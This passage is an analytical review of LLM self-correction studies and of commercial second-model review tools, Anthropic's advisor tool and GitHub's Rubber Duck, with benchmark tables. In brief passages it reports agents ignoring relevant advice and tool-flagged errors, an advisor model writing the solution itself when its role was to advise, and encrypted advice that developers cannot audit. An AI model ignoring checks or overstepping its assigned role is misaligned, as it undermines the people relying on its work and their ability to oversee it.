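To find where self-critique fails, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separately tested whether models could notice that a solution was wrong, find the faulty step, and produce a correct solution. The tests used DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. The table covers only the problems each model first got wrong.

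| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Corrected without a hint | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Corrected with own location hint | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it recognised. The correction prompt asks the model to go through the solution again, and a second calculation can be right even if the model would have called the first one correct. The recognition figures may also reflect bias more than skill. They cover only incorrect solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

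Li argues that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to correct than slips in arithmetic. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. DeepSeek corrected 5 of only 30 errors, and its confidence interval overlaps those of the weaker models. The models also classified their own errors.

The paper's abstract states that location hints hurt all three models, but its table shows that they hurt only two. DeepSeek improved from 5 corrections to 8 with hints. Each model produced its own hints, so a wrong hint may have directed the model to the wrong step.

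Samanta and colleagues' experiments support that explanation. Their models wrote solutions as numbered steps, looked for the first faulty one, deleted it and everything after it, and continued from there. The models corrected 2.7 times as many solutions when the part they kept had no errors as when it still had one. Errors were also easier to find in numbered steps than in continuous text. The researchers treated the judgments of three Claude models as the true location of the first error, and all three agreed in 68% of cases.

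When the models also had to decide whether an answer was wrong, the procedure corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and changed 3.9% of the right ones to wrong ones. Over repeated rounds, the models recognised a shrinking share of the correct answers they checked. Some of this decline comes from selection, since a correct answer leaves the loop once the model approves it, leaving the ones it tends to doubt. Those answers are still at risk, because each further round gives the model another chance to replace them.

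### Self-critique in newer models

The bias towards doubt persists in newer models. *LUCID* (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the steps of mathematical solutions from PRM800K. Its ratings were too generous by 2.7 percentage points in the first fifth of a solution, but in the last fifth they implied that 59.9% of the steps were sound, when 92.1% were. The proposed causes are that doubt builds up over a long text, that late steps are longer and more complex, and that the model confuses a step's soundness with its closeness to the final answer. GPT-5-mini wasn't judging its own work, but a critic that reads a long trajectory could have the same bias. A prompt-based correction that used some expert labels cut the gap between ratings and truth almost ninefold, so the bias is at least partly fixable.

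*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes reasoning models such as GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning, and compares always keeping the first answer, always revising it, and letting a trained gate decide. The best choice varied with the model and the task. Reasoning models already deliberate before their first answer, so for them the experiment measures what another round of revision adds.

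There is still little evidence on models near the frontier. Samanta and colleagues tested none. One of the clearer results comes from the Caddie experiments, where Kimi K3 lowered its own score on both versions of MuSiQue.

### Conditions that favour self-critique

In the 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables models to correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for instance, it can check each name separately. The survey also counts Game of 24 among the tasks that are easy to check, yet GPT-4's self-critique failed there until the prompt made it check step by step. Self-critique requires the model to actually perform the check, however easily a program could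 do it, and Bohnet and colleagues' prompt worked because it made the check hard to skip.

Explicit rules make that possible, and results from tools can replace much of the model's own judgment. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to test whether the web links in their answers worked. Only 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were dead. GPT-5-nano called the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. A reliable check helps only a model that acts on the result. Kamoi and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is producing feedback, and that models can use feedback when it is reliable. That looks too optimistic given this case and the *Feedback Friction* experiments.

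Models can also be trained to critique. Many of the trained systems in the survey used more than 100,000 examples, and the survey left open whether fewer would be enough. Critique-Guided Improvement later succeeded with about 32,000, although its critic was a separate model that learned from GPT-4o's critiques.

For critique to help, the model must also make enough errors. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly in the test by Huang and colleagues, so making 5% of those correct answers wrong would cancel the benefit of fixing all nine mistakes. With the rates that Samanta and colleagues measured, the formula from *The Intervention Paradox* gives a break-even point of 3.9/(10.8 + 3.9), so on average their procedure helps only a model that gets more than about 27% of the answers wrong. A high failure rate does not guarantee that critique will work, however. GPT-4-Turbo still failed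 79% of the travel requests after up to ten rounds with critics that listed its violations.

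## The advisor tool and Rubber Duck: whole-transcript review in commercial agents

Anthropic and GitHub both offer tools that have a second model critique an agent's work, instead of relying on the agent to critique itself. Both tools launched in April 2026. Anthropic's advisor tool sends everything the agent has done to a model that is usually more capable. GitHub's Rubber Duck uses a reviewing model from a different developer. Both companies report gains, but they tested their own products, and neither has published the comparison that would best show where the gains come from.

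### How the advisor tool works

Anthropic's main models are, from least to most capable, Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. A developer typically picks a cheaper one as the agent and a stronger one as the advisor. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the product documentation, describes each consultation as follows:

1. The agent calls the advisor as it would any other tool, but the call is empty. The agent decides only when to ask.
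2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the full transcript, including the standing instructions, the tool definitions, every earlier message and tool result, and whatever the agent has written so far in the current turn.
3. The advisor reasons about the transcript and writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens.
4. The server removes the reasoning and passes the advice to the agent, which carries on with the task.

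The advice can be a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. Like Caddie's self-call tool, the advisor tool gives the agent no way to ask a specific question in the call, but the agent can write its question into the transcript first. Anthropic's suggested prompt relies on this. If the agent has found evidence against the advice, the prompt tells it to state the conflict and consult the advisor again.

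The advisor has no tools, so it can't open a file that the agent skipped or rerun a test. If the transcript is too long for the advisor, the call fails and the agent continues without advice. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the advisor reads the whole conversation from scratch at every call, so each consultation costs more as the task goes on.

Developers can't always read the advice either. Opus 4.8 still returns it as plain text, but with the newest Opus model as advisor, the server encrypts the advice and decrypts it only for the agent. A developer then can't check whether the agent ignored good advice, or whether the advisor wrote the solution itself, as Opus often did in *Steer, Don't Solve* when its prompt allowed code.

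### Large gains for Haiku, small ones for Sonnet

Anthropic's launch post, *The advisor strategy* (2026), compares Sonnet 4.6 with and without Opus 4.6 as its advisor on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of coding problems in nine programming languages. With the advisor, Sonnet scored 2.7 percentage points higher and cost 11.9% less per task. An expensive advisor can lower the total cost because it writes little, and a good plan can save the agent many failed attempts.

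But the two runs differed in more than the advisor. Without the advisor, Sonnet used adaptive thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. With the advisor, Sonnet had thinking turned off and used a system prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding. Turning off thinking probably saved some money by itself, and it may also have hidden part of the advisor's benefit. The gain is about eight of the 300 problems, averaged over five trials.

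The gain for Haiku 4.5 is much larger, and the comparison is cleaner because both runs had thinking turned off and neither used the coding prompt. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web research, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its advisor. With 1,266 questions, a gain of 21.5 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Anthropic acknowledges that the benefit shrinks as the agent's ability approaches the advisor's. *Advisor-Executor Dynamic Delivers Adaptive Planning*, which appears to be an automated summary of the launch material, reports that Sonnet scored 58.1% alone and 60.4% with Opus on BrowseComp. The summary gets Sonnet's version wrong, but its baseline agrees with the launch post, where Haiku's 41.2% is 29% below Sonnet's solo score. If the figures are right, Sonnet gained only 2.3 points. Sonnet had fewer failures to fix, but that explains only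 part of why it gained less than Haiku, because the advisor's net gain equalled 27% of Haiku's failures and about 5% of Sonnet's.

A wider gap brings back a larger gain. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor on 482 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. Krohn, in *Fable 5 as Advisor*, a podcast episode, relays the numbers:

| | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
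|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | just over 75% | $0.75 |
| Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as advisor | 84% | $1.40 |
| Fable 5 alone | 92% | over $2 |

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes the pair as within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price. That is accurate but flattering, because Sonnet 5 alone gets more than 80% of Fable 5's score at about a third of the price. Adding the advisor closed roughly half of the gap between the two models and nearly doubled the cost of running Sonnet. The agent consulted Fable 5 only about once per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*.

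### When the agent should ask

Without prompting, agents often call the advisor too rarely, especially on coding tasks. Anthropic recommends a first call after the agent has looked at a few files but before it commits to an approach, and, on difficult tasks, another after it has written its changes and run the tests.

Anthropic also tested a short reminder, which the harness adds before the agent's second turn if the agent hasn't yet consulted the advisor. The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet, and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate. Opus usually consults the advisor often enough without the reminder.

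Agents that received the reminder called the advisor immediately in 98% of attempts with Haiku and 74% with Sonnet. On tasks where the agent would normally have made its first call at turn 7 or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic's explanation is that an early call gives the advisor little transcript to read and can replace a better call later. The alarms in *The Intervention Paradox* also did harm by interrupting too early, although they carried no advice.

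A stricter prompt, which requires the agent to consult the advisor before changing any file, had mixed effects. A close variant raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7.5 points on an internal coding benchmark but lowered its accuracy by about 4 points on a web-reading benchmark. A similar rule raised Opus's scores by 7 to 10 points on tasks where Opus had been consulting the advisor too little, but it also made Opus ask for advice on tasks that needed no planning. The net effect on a mixed set of tasks was roughly zero. Anthropic gives few sample sizes for these experiments, so the differences of 3 or 4 points are hard to judge.

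### An outside test of timing

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested timing with Google's models. The agent was Gemini 3 Flash, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the task and the trajectory so far and recommended next steps. A separate controller, ARIA, decided when to consult. It learned from the final result of each training run, with a return of

G = Y − κN

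where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, N is the number of consultations and κ is the price of one. The controller doesn't read the text of the run. It uses only the stage of the task, whether any output has appeared and whether it contained an error, and whether the agent has already had advice.

The table gives success rates. Every version with advice allowed at most four consultations per task.

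| When the advisor was consulted | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-Bench Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Once, at the start | 24.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| When the coordinating model asked | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| At random points | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| At every decision point | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| By rules based on Anthropic's advice | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
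| By learned timing | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Advisor does the task itself | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

On SWE-bench, random timing, the Anthropic-style rules and learned timing all used between 2.5 and 2.8 consultations per task, so the 20-point spread among them comes from when the advice arrived. A single consultation at the start was nearly worthless, which supports Anthropic's recommendation to let the agent look around first. The rules did well on coding but no better than random timing on customer service, where the learned controller placed 82% of its consultations in the middle of the task. Each test set had only 40 or 50 tasks, run three times, so the 6.7-point lead of learned timing over the rules on SWE-bench amounts to ten runs out of 150.

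The third row is closest to Anthropic's design because a model controls the timing of requests. That model made only 0.41 requests per SWE-bench task, and 77% of them came in the last third of the run. Anthropic's own models may do better because the tool's description encourages early calls.

An experiment by Lance Martin, an Anthropic engineer, also favours advice during the task. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a second-hand account by a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, Fable 5's initial ranking was negatively correlated with what later worked. The benefit came from later checkpoints, when Fable 5 redirected Sonnet 5, which tended to keep pursuing small improvements without reconsidering its approach.

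Even with learned timing, 58% of the remaining SWE-bench failures happened mainly because the agent ignored relevant advice. *Feedback Friction* found the same weakness in single answers. To prevent this, Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the agent to give the advice "serious weight" and not to treat a passing test of its own as proof that the advisor is wrong. It also tells the agent to adapt if a recommended step fails or a source contradicts a specific claim, which should limit the damage from bad advice. Anthropic hasn't published how often agents ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

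### Rubber Duck: a reviewer from another model family

GitHub's Rubber Duck is named after programmers' habit of explaining a problem to a rubber duck to notice their own mistakes. It is part of Copilot CLI, a coding agent that lets users choose the model. In the launch version, the agent ran on a Claude model and the reviewer on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had when producing it.

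Copilot can request a review at three main points: after drafting a plan, after making a complex change, and after writing tests but before running them. GitHub expects the review of the plan to help most, because a bad decision is easiest to correct before the agent builds on it. The agent can also ask for help when it is stuck, and the user can ask for a review at any time.

Rubber Duck is a global critic of the code more than of the coding agent's trajectory. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the coding agent passes its current plan, code or tests to the reviewer, which can explore the codebase but can't change it. The reviewer can therefore check a claim against the actual files, which Anthropic's advisor can't do. But the coding agent chooses what to submit, and GitHub doesn't say that the reviewer gets the full transcript. If the agent has lost track of a requirement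 in the user's request, its submission may omit that requirement too.

For each problem, the reviewer describes the effect and suggests a fix. It separates problems that would make the work fail from less serious ones. It has instructions to ignore style and to say so if it finds no problems, which should reduce needless changes. The agent decides what to do with the critique.

In one of GitHub's examples, from the forum software NodeBB, the agent's new code stopped writing a database value that three other files still read. The pages for confirming an email address and the clean-up code would have stopped working without an error message. A reviewer that looked only at the changed lines would probably have missed this. In another example, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, so most of the categories vanished from search results. A careful check of that piece of code alone could have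 found the mistake.

### What GitHub's percentages leave out

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6 alone. GitHub doesn't give the three underlying scores, so the gain in points is unknown. It would be about three points if Opus led Sonnet by four, or about nine if Opus led by twelve.

The gains on harder problems suggest that the number was small. On problems that involve at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer, and on the hardest problems from three trials it scored 4.8% higher. GitHub doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases, or how many problems each group contains. If the hardest problems are the ones Sonnet happened to fail in those trials, it would probably score somewhat better on them in a new run even without a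 reviewer.

In May 2026, GitHub extended Rubber Duck to agents that run on GPT models, with Claude as the reviewer, and upgraded the reviewer for Claude agents to GPT-5.5. It published no new measurements, so there is no evidence yet that Claude reviewing GPT agents works as well as GPT reviewing Claude agents.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. Ten models reviewed wrong and correct implementations of the same requests. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Depending on the model, reviewers told apart only 4% to 19% of the matched pairs. The GPT models were newer than those in Rubber Duck, and the reviewers worked with limited information. Still, if the pattern holds, a Claude agent would get many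 false alarms from its GPT reviewer, while a GPT agent would get too few warnings from its Claude reviewer.

### A stronger reviewer, a different one, or a fresh look

The gains could have three causes. The reviewer may be more capable than the agent, or it may be equally capable but make different mistakes. It is also possible that any model, including the agent's own, might do better when it stops working on the next step and rereads the whole task from a fresh prompt.

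Anthropic has published results for the agent alone, the agent with a stronger advisor, and, on SWE-bench Pro, the advisor alone. The advisor was stronger than the agent and also read with a fresh prompt, so the results don't show how much each difference contributed to any improvement. GitHub has compared Sonnet alone, Sonnet with GPT-5.4 as reviewer, and Opus alone. Its reviewer came from a different model family and also read with a fresh prompt. It may also have been stronger than Sonnet, but the launch post gives no score for GPT-5.4 alone on the same tasks.

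The missing control is a run in which the agent's own model acts as the reviewer, with the same prompt, timing and number of calls. Anthropic could run it easily, because the advisor tool accepts an advisor of equal capability. If Sonnet advising Sonnet achieved most of the gain, neither extra ability nor a different model family would be the main cause. Comparing this control with a reviewer from another family that has about the same ability as the agent would then isolate the effect of changing family. GitHub's comparison would also need a reviewer from the agent's own family that is as strong as GPT-5.4.

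*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to these controls. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Opus then reviewed them in a fresh session, and so did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Song scored the reviews with F1, the same measure as in the taxonomy experiment.

Opus scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had produced the work, which is not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from Opus in a new session either. But the two models found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus in new sessions. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over Opus may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer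 rather than from using a different model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, scored no higher than Opus reviewing its own work, so using a different model does not always improve the review.

This is a small study by one author, and the records of the Opus reviews don't include the model's raw output. It measured only whether reviewers found errors, and no agent had to use the feedback to finish a task.

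The nearest evidence on agent tasks is the self-advice experiment in *AdviSD*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent in both companies' launch tests, gained several points on one benchmark when it advised itself, and almost nothing on average across the others. Self-advice could account for much of a gain as small as 2.7 points from a stronger advisor, or a few percent from a different one. Haiku's gain of 21.5 points is harder to explain that way, and the most likely cause is the advisor's greater ability.
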